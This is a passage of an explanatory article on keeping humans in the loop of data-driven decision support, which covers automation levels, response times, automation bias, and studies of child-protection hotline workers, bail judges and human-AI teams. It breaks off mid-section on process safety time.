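# Human judgement in data-driven decision support, and the argument that people are too slow

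## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A decision-support system is software that turns data into a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to inform a decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who are getting worse, factories to flag machines that are wearing out, and public agencies to flag families in which a child may be at risk. Whoever installs one must choose whether a person will decide what to do about each flag or the system will act by itself. The first arrangement is usually called "human in the loop".

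The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator (a valve, a motor) changes something, which alters the next reading. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people now use the phrase, reproduces a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues in which a person joins a loop that could run without one. It contrasts this person, who has a job to do, with a colleague kept in the loop in the everyday sense, who is sent the news and normally not expected to respond. *Humanwashing* argues that describing a human as "in" or "on" the loop tells the reader little about who controls what. Following a single signal through the system makes that easier to see.

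### One signal, from sensor to action

A centrifugal pump in a factory moves liquid through pipes by spinning it outwards. Technicians bolt a vibration sensor to the pump. The sensor in *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) takes 6,664 samples a second and sends them over Bluetooth to a central gateway. Raw samples are of little use, so software condenses them. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), which uses data from a petrochemical company in Qatar, computes the average, variability and trend of the readings within a sliding window. Changes in the vibration pattern can point to imbalance or misalignment, as *ECNN* (2025) explains.

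A trained model then turns these summaries into a prediction. The models in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) classify the pump's condition as normal operation, early warning or critical alert. Documented failures are so rare that the researchers had to add synthetic fault signals to the data, which leaves some doubt about how well such a model would perform on real faults. Predictive maintenance means using sensor data in this way to forecast a failure, so that repairs can be made before it happens.

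Up to this point the software has described the pump. A recommendation, such as "slow to half speed and inspect the bearing", proposes what to do. It depends on things outside the vibration data, such as whether the plant has a spare pump and what happens downstream if the flow drops, so the same prediction can support opposite recommendations in two plants. The next step is the decision whether to follow the recommendation, and the last is the action, when the motor slows.

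In another example, a teacher calls a child-protection hotline about a bruise. While the hotline worker takes the call, software searches the agency's records on the family and displays a risk score, such as 17 out of 20. The worker decides whether to send an investigator. The steps are the same as in the pump example, except that records replace the sensor, a risk score replaces the failure forecast, and there is often no explicit recommendation. Here the action affects people, who can be harmed if an investigator visits unnecessarily or fails to visit when needed.

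### What happens if nobody does anything

The arrangements differ most clearly in what happens when the person does not respond. Baum and Laux base their definitions on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in running AI systems.

With a *human in the loop*, no action happens until a person approves it. If the pump operator is away from her desk when the alert appears, the pump keeps running at full speed. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The pump slows down automatically, but the operator can stop or reverse the change. Under *full automation*, which many writers call "out of the loop", the machine decides and acts with no person approving or supervising the individual action. On the hotline, having a human in the loop means that no investigator leaves until the worker approves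 it. With a human on the loop, the system might dispatch an investigator for any score above 18 unless the worker cancels.

Baum and Laux count a person whose signature is mandatory as in the loop, however routine signing has become, because nothing takes effect without it. The signature does not show whether that person is thinking about the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes up this gap in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases and advises organisations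 to treat a system as if it ran autonomously wherever people rely on it heavily. It does not report how often officers agreed with the tool, and frequent agreement alone would not show that they had stopped judging, since officers who judged each case carefully would also often agree with an accurate tool.

The border between on the loop and full automation has a similar problem. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, uses the same three categories but counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. Timing can also weaken supervision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in treating periodic review after the event as an "asynchronous" form of on-the-loop oversight. Such a review may well lead engineers to correct the alarm threshold for next month,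 but it came too late for the pump that broke last Tuesday, so the system's action in that case was fully automated.

### The ten levels

Engineers have had a finer scale than these three categories since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised it while studying remotely operated underwater vehicles, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan simplified it in 1992, and Inagaki (2003) reprints that version in *Adaptive Automation*. The table paraphrases the 1992 version and adds a right-hand column that applies the test of silence.

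| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists every option | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
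| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so determines | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action has already happened |

Most of the practical disagreement is over levels 4 to 7. At level 4 the pump operator's screen suggests half speed, and she has to set it herself at the controls. At level 5 she presses "approve" and the software changes the speed, which makes the change quicker to carry out but still requires her approval. At level 6 the screen shows a countdown, and the pump slows after sixty seconds unless she cancels. Little on the display differs from level 5, but doing nothing now allows the change instead of preventing it.

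A veto is useful only if the countdown gives her enough time to notice and understand the message. With a two-second countdown, level 6 works like level 7 in practice. At level 7, the system slows the pump and then informs her. Whether she is still on the loop depends on whether she can undo the action while that still matters. She can speed a pump up again unless the liquid has set hard in the pipe, but nobody can undo an investigator's visit to a family's home.

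The scale does not measure speed. Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system used in airliners at level 4. When another aircraft comes too close, the system issues a spoken instruction such as "climb", and the pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. The system cannot move the controls, and the pilots may disregard an instruction if they are certain it is wrong. They remain in the loop even though they have only seconds to act, after long training for that one response.

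### Four functions, automated separately

A single level for a whole system also hides a good deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- information acquisition: gathering the data, as radar does;
- information analysis: working out what the data mean, including forecasts, as when a laptop estimates its remaining battery life;
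- decision selection: choosing what to do;
- action implementation: doing it.

The factory pump can therefore combine fully automatic acquisition and analysis with a human decision. The sensor and model run day and night without anyone's approval, the operator chooses whether to slow the pump, and a motor controller carries out her choice. Saying that "AI runs the maintenance" in such a plant describes only acquisition and analysis, two of the four functions. The hotline has the same profile, except that a person also carries out the action.

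Automating only the last function can be very useful. Inagaki discusses the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots made the right decision and pulled up as soon as the ground-proximity alarm sounded, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki judges that a mechanism to help carry out their decision, by retracting the brakes automatically when they applied maximum thrust, could have prevented the crash.

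The early functions matter more than they seem to, because they determine what the person gets to see. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the cockpit fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the take-off decision speed, because the designers judged that the crew should not hear it sooner. Whoever chooses the records behind a family's risk score makes the same kind of choice, long before anyone calls about the family.

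### Available time, response time and two kinds of error

Whether a person can usefully hold the decision depends first on a comparison of two durations. *Available time* runs from a usable signal to the last moment at which acting still prevents the harm. *Response time* runs from the same signal to a completed action, and it has several parts:

response time = notice + diagnosis + approval + execution

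A person can prevent the harm only if they respond within the time available. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pump alert comes ten minutes before the last moment at which stopping the pump would save it. The operator takes two minutes to notice the alert, three to check it, five to get a supervisor's approval and one to stop the pump. The response takes eleven minutes, so the pump is lost. The plant could save it by automating the decision. It could also let the operator stop the pump without approval, which would cut the response to six minutes.

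Available time is not a fixed property of the pump either. The clock starts at the usable signal, so an earlier signal lengthens it. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* aims to predict abnormal behaviour minutes ahead and notes that most work in the field looks further out. (Forecasting a failure is in any case a different task from a protective trip, the automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a set limit.)

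A *false alarm* is a warning with no real fault behind it, and a *miss* is a real fault with no warning. Lowering the threshold for an alert tends to catch faults sooner but produce more false alarms; raising it does the reverse. The pump study that used synthetic faults set one of its two kinds of threshold at the 95th percentile of past readings. About one past reading in twenty lies above that threshold, whether or not anything was wrong. If the pump kept behaving as before and the software checked one reading a minute against that threshold alone, it would raise about 72 alerts a day. This is presumably one reason the researchers combined it with fixed engineering limits.

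On the hotline, a false alarm sends an investigator to a family that didn't need one, and a miss leaves a child in danger. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, so any case for letting a machine act has to compare the expected harm from human and machine decisions as well as their speed.

### Too slow, or too many

When people say that humans "can't keep up" with machines, they may mean that a person is too slow to make one decision in time, or that there are too many decisions for the person to handle. A pump operator who has ten minutes to do eleven minutes' work has the first problem, and a second operator wouldn't help if the steps must be done in order. A hotline worker may have enough time for any single call but still have the second problem. If each call takes twelve minutes, she can take forty in an eight-hour shift, so on a day with sixty calls, either twenty families wait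 or every family gets less attention. More staff would solve her problem, and a better way of sorting the calls might too.

Short deadlines and heavy volume can look alike from outside, since both lead to late or careless decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping under heavy volume. The approver can still refuse but no longer has time to find out whether she should. Heavy volume can also make a workable deadline too short, as when an alert that must be acted on within ten minutes waits nine of them behind seventy false alarms.

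### The two arguments

Those who want a person to make the decision point first to the limits of models. A model learns from past cases and does well as long as new ones resemble them. EDPS gives the example of a welfare applicant whose income records contradict the declared income, or whose hardship nobody has documented. A caseworker can make enquiries, while the software has only the file. Similarly, a pump operator may know that contractors are drilling next to the pump and that the vibration comes from the drill. The second argument is about responsibility. Human Rights Watch argues that if a weapon selects its own target, it becomes hard and perhaps unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody can punish the machine. A hotline worker who sends an investigator can give the family her reasons, and she and her agency can answer for them. On this view,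 requiring a person's approval before action allows errors to be caught before anyone acts on them, and makes someone responsible for any that get through.

The opposing case, the latency argument, is that a decision should be automated when a person cannot respond before the harm occurs. The usual industrial example is predictive maintenance, where a sensor detects a fault and a model flags it within moments, but the bearing seizes before anyone reads the alert. If a pump will wreck itself in thirty seconds and no operator can respond in under two minutes, requiring an operator's approval guarantees the damage every time the alarm is genuine, however good the operator's judgement. Defenders of the argument conclude that the machine should stop the pump itself. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, apply similar reasoning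 to aircraft and spacecraft. They find human approval better suited to separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and human supervision of a machine that acts independently better suited to cases where human decisions may be too slow. They also accept that the machine may have to act without an operator where regular communication with one is impossible.

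## What does human judgement add to a model's decision?

The accuracy argument for keeping a person in the loop depends on her catching the model's errors, but she can also add her own by overturning correct recommendations. A good model is right most of the time, so she has many more chances to make a decision worse than to improve it.

A little algebra shows how selective she has to be. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model's recommendation is right, *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that she corrects, and *s* the share of its right ones that she spoils. Then:

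accuracy with review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Review beats the model alone only if the corrections, (1 − a)c, outnumber the spoiled cases, as. That is the same as:

c / s > a / (1 − a)

If a model is right in 73 cases out of 100, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the model is right in 90, she must be more than nine times as likely, and if it is right in 99, more than ninety-nine times. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are, but it shows that defenders of human review must establish that the reviewer has some way of telling the model's wrong recommendations from its right ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) works out a fuller version of this condition and tests it on seven clinical datasets. Combining people with AI did not reliably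 outperform both people alone and AI alone, and the paper describes a "dominance trap" where the AI was already performing very well.

### Where a person's advantage could come from

Human judgement may add knowledge that isn't in the data. The pump operator, for example, knows that contractors are drilling nearby, and a bail judge may learn in court that a defendant has started treatment for an addiction.

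A person may also notice that the data are wrong, or that conditions have changed since the model was trained. If a plant starts pumping a thicker liquid, the pump will vibrate differently, and a model trained on the old liquid may classify the change as wear. The best-known example of someone doubting a machine's input is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. In 1983 a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack unlikely, partly because there were so few missiles, and he was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* tells the story but warns against concluding much from one case. There is also a selection bias, since an operator who dismisses a genuine pump alarm doesn't become famous.

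Finally, a person can weigh costs that nobody gave the model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) cites a finding by Van Donselaar and colleagues that store managers could complement automated ordering software by changing its stock orders to account for factors it ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop.

Overrides of this last kind are hard to evaluate. Suppose a hotline worker closes a case with a risk score of 18 because an investigator visited the family last week. She may accept the prediction and still think another visit would achieve nothing. A study that compares her decision only with the family's level of risk will count it as a mistake.

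### A hotline with miscalculated scores

Hotline workers at the child-protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received some wrong risk scores by accident, which researchers could hardly have arranged deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title, examined how the workers responded.

The county introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each child named in a call, one model estimates the chance of another call about that child, and a second estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home. The software converts these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval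 to close the case without an investigation.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. The model could therefore treat a family with past agency involvement as having none. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off.

Workers could not see the fault on the screen, because the tool displayed neither its inputs nor its reasons. However, they had the content of the call and could open the administrative records, where the history was still correct. The researchers later recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

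| What the worker saw | Share sent to investigation |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that the correct score did not justify | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or should have been lower | around 30% |

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among families shown with the same score, they sent those whose risk was understated to investigation about twice as often as the others. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, a family that should have had the mandatory label was about as likely to be investigated as one that was correctly labelled.

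They were much worse at handling scores that were too high. They followed a wrong mandatory label in 57% of cases, only nine percentage points less often than they followed the label overall. Below the top of the scale, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

A worker who agrees with the recalculated score may still be wrong about the family, so the researchers also checked what happened after investigators visited. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had noticed real risk.

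The study's main weakness is that the fault did not affect scores at random. It depended partly on the family's history, so the affected families may have differed in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the data with a regression covering 23,626 calls from before and after the launch, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. They again found that workers avoided most of the errors that understated scores could have caused, but also found a slight tendency to follow mandatory labels shown in error, though that estimate was imprecise. These adjustments cannot fully make up for the lack of random assignment.

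De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could look at the underlying records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. They leave open whether staff who start with the tool would do as well. That question is part of the wider problem of people losing skills to automation.

### Judges who overrule a working algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether people can improve on a sound score, as distinct from catching a broken one. It studies bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges departed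 from the recommendation for 12% of the low-risk defendants the algorithm would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained.

Comparing a judge with an algorithm is harder than it sounds. A strict judge who detains many people may see little misconduct among those she releases even if her judgement is poor. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of the 800 go on to miss a court date or face a new arrest, a rate of 20%. Suppose also that the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have had a rate of 17%. Then:

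judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate = 20% − 17% = 3 percentage points

A positive difference means the judge's disagreements with the algorithm made release decisions less accurate. Nobody can observe the algorithm's rate directly, because she detained some of the people it would have released. But cases reach the judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate the rate from similar defendants other judges had released.

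On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made override decisions that were no better than random ones.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also used the information in the algorithm's file similarly. They differed in how they used private information, which is available to the judge but not to the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime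 while on release, the weaker judges also became more likely to detain others. Their release rate was about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later, with no detectable improvement in accuracy.

These results depend on the estimate of what detained defendants would have done, though Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they estimated it in several ways. A larger limitation is that the study does not measure how well judges weigh other consequences, because the law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. The study is therefore a good test of whether judges know something useful about that risk. The algorithm was also working as designed, so the judges had no faulty scores like those in Allegheny to catch.

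Based on the two studies, letting humans override the model looks like a poor general rule. Extra information helped the hotline workers and about one judge in ten, but most judges appear to have used it badly. A court could let only its better judges override the model, but it would have to identify them by their results, because their age and experience would not distinguish them.

### What the experiments show on average

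A hotline and a bail court might both be unusual cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help.

To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and house-price prediction, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average was better by half a standard deviation.

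People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. They did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better in a given experiment, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the first comparison is the relevant one for a hospital, and it shows that software helps on average. A factory that could let the software act alone needs the second comparison, where the average result favours using whichever performs better alone.

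The average conceals a sharp split. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same kind of participants, the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
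|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants corrected far more of the AI's answers than they spoiled with the birds, but spoiled more than they corrected with the hotel reviews, where their own accuracy was barely better than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, since none of the comparisons isolates it. It does fit the condition on *c* and *s*, because someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little chance of telling which of the AI's verdicts are wrong.

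The pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Almost all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and much of it remains unexplained. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so the analysis mostly tests one way of working together. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Experiments that measure average accuracy on an intact model are also poorly suited to studying rare but serious input faults.

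### Trials and reanalyses since then

Newer and larger evidence has not changed the average much. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents carried out the search, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. Even so, the same pattern appeared with a different generation of technology.

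Trials with physicians look similar. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, reviews several. In one, Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4, a language model. These physicians' diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better than that of physicians using conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself in an exploratory comparison. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone, so it is unclear whether the physicians added anything. Stronger models will make it harder for them to do so, because physicians will have to correct a larger share of the model's errors or spoil a smaller share of its right answers.

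The most encouraging recent result for human judgement comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in an American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, which it was free to ignore. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than those in the comparison group, although the agency investigated no more families overall.

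The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they did not get this result by following the score. Their meeting notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarized in the score, they talked more about what it left out, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed.

The random assignment shows that the software helped the teams, but not whether the teams improved on the algorithm's decisions, because the algorithm didn't decide alone for any group of families. Grimon and Mills judged that such a group would be neither legal nor practicable. They instead estimated how an algorithm-only system would have performed and concluded that teams with the score would probably beat it, though this part of their argument is weaker than the trial itself.

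The child-protection result also appears to contradict the study of judges. One likely reason is that the bail algorithm predicted misconduct before trial, the same outcome the researchers used to evaluate it. The child-protection algorithm predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years, while Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records. Placement in care is only a stand-in for what the agency wants to prevent. It also reflects how much danger a child is in rather than how much a visit would help. People have more to contribute when the outcome a model predicts differs from the real goal.

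### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

People often fail to correct a model even when they have evidence that it is wrong, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, against other available evidence. This bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it.

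Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

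Across 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. This difference is the omission effect. The events were easy to spot, since almost everyone without the aid spotted them. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though one glance at a gauge would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

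Students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 against 83.68. But the aid itself was right on 88, so the students added almost nothing to it. The averages imply that they corrected between five and six of its twelve errors and failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events it got right. In the terms used earlier, *c* was about 47% and *s* about 6%, a ratio only just above what is needed to beat the aid alone.

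The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, thinking it gave the right notification about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people can end up following an aid that is wrong. They may not check the other evidence, they may check it and decide to trust the machine instead, or they may look at the contradiction without taking it in. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on it, and few of those who did had first checked all the information they needed.

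People may follow a recommendation for reasons other than inattention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency raised the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more criticism if the release goes wrong. If so, better displays or more careful checking would not remove the effect.

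Results from experiments with students may not fully carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and five of the nine positive studies used online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Professionals who care about the result may be more willing to make that effort.

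Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. In 12 of the 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

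Recent studies in pathology, where specialists diagnose disease from tissue samples, give lower figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial run by the model's developers. Harm from adopting a wrong AI answer occurred in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%. This rate is low mostly because the model was rarely wrong. Its prediction was incorrect in only 120 observations, and harm occurred in one in ten of those. A hospital that installed a less accurate model could expect a rate above 0.2%, even if its pathologists were just as careful.

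### When a reviewer improves accuracy

Some obvious remedies for automation bias don't work. In a second experiment, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining how automation bias works cut the average number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second approver, or a line to the manual, may therefore achieve very little.

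People add most to a model's decision when they have independent information. The Allegheny workers were able to catch understated scores because they could also get the facts from the caller and the original records. Had the tool replaced those records with a summary of its own faulty inputs, the workers might well have trusted the summary, a possibility that De-Arteaga and colleagues raise. Independent information is also the only protection against omission errors, since a person who looks only at flagged cases will never see the ones that the model failed to flag. But the information has to be relevant to the outcome. Most of the bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, and would have done better to ignore them.

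Reviewers also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, in which participants had no practice and were not told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12, and without it slightly worse, by 0.17, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

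The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, though the gain was again too uncertain to rule out zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations mainly help people who can learn when to believe them. No experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Their reanalysis weakens the case for applying results from one half-hour session to a worker who has used the same system for two years, though it doesn't overturn the meta-analysis.

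Experience improves judgement only if people learn how their decisions turned out, and in public services they often learn this for only one kind of decision. When a hotline team sends an investigator, the agency learns what the investigator found. When the team closes the case instead, usually nobody checks on the family, so a worker can miss many children in danger without knowing it. A judge likewise never learns whether a defendant she detained would have returned to court. An agency could find out what its workers miss by following up a random sample of the cases it closes.

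Finally, a reviewer has to know which kinds of case the model gets wrong so that she can concentrate her overrides there. Watching the model fail seems to teach this better than being told. In the life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, participants who had seen the aid fail during training relied on it less than those who had only seen it work. General suspicion isn't enough, though, because a person who distrusts every recommendation equally is as likely to override a right answer as a wrong one.

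Where an organisation already knows that, it can divide the work in advance instead of asking a person to check every decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. This too is a correlation, but it fits the experiment with the birds and the hotel reviews, where the AI was equally accurate on both tasks and would have done best handling the reviews alone and having a person's help on the birds. For a factory pump, the plant might rely on the model during steady running and have the operator judge every alert during start-up, if its records show that most of the false alarms occur then.

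## How much time does a person need to respond well?

A reviewer who catches a model's mistake too late is no help. In the invented pump example, the operator missed her ten-minute deadline by one minute. Getting a supervisor's approval took the most time, more than the thinking that people usually have in mind when they call humans slow. Each part of the delay has its own remedies, so a plant should examine the parts separately before concluding that a person is too slow.

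### The parts of a response

In 2005 a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and caused an explosion. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), guidance issued after the explosion, divides an operator's response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. Many workplaces add a fifth part, getting approval.

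*Noticing* a problem is quick if someone is present and the alarm is clear, but very slow if nobody is looking. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that if operators find a problem only on their rounds, once every four hours, the plant has to allow at least four hours for detection. If the evidence is a laboratory sample, the plant must count the time between samples, the trip to the laboratory, the wait and the analysis. A sensor with an alarm reduces detection time to moments. Decision-support software can therefore save hours in detection without taking any decision away from a person.

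*Understanding* means working out whether the alarm is real and what caused it. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that on a well-run site the operator may never have faced the situation. Many companies now put a troubleshooting guide in the control system, where the operator can open it with one click. A model that names the likely cause could save more time, but she may follow its suggestion without checking.

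People can do most of the *deciding* in advance. In an earlier paper, *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) notes that operators often have no time to look up a procedure when a critical alarm sounds, so they must practise the response until it is second nature. His guides put any immediate action, by the operator or the system, before the check on whether the alarm is real.

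The time spent *getting approval* depends on who has authority, and better software does little to shorten it when an operator's supervisor is in a meeting. The Process Safety Leadership Group advises caution about counting an alarm as protection at all if the operator must consult a supervisor before choosing a response.

*Acting* may take a few seconds if the operator can close a valve from the control room. If the valve is manual, she may have to radio a colleague to walk over and close it. Fitting a motor to the valve would remove the walk, and she would still decide whether to close it.

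In the pump example, a guide that cut the checking from three minutes to one would shorten the response to nine minutes, just inside the ten available. That would save the pump, though dropping the supervisor's approval would leave a much larger margin.

### Process safety time

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries first work out how long a plant takes to become dangerous. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes its definition of *process safety time* from BS EN 61511, a standard for automatic safety systems. Process safety time is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety system does not act.

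For an alarm, they estimate it from the moment the reading reaches the alarm setting:
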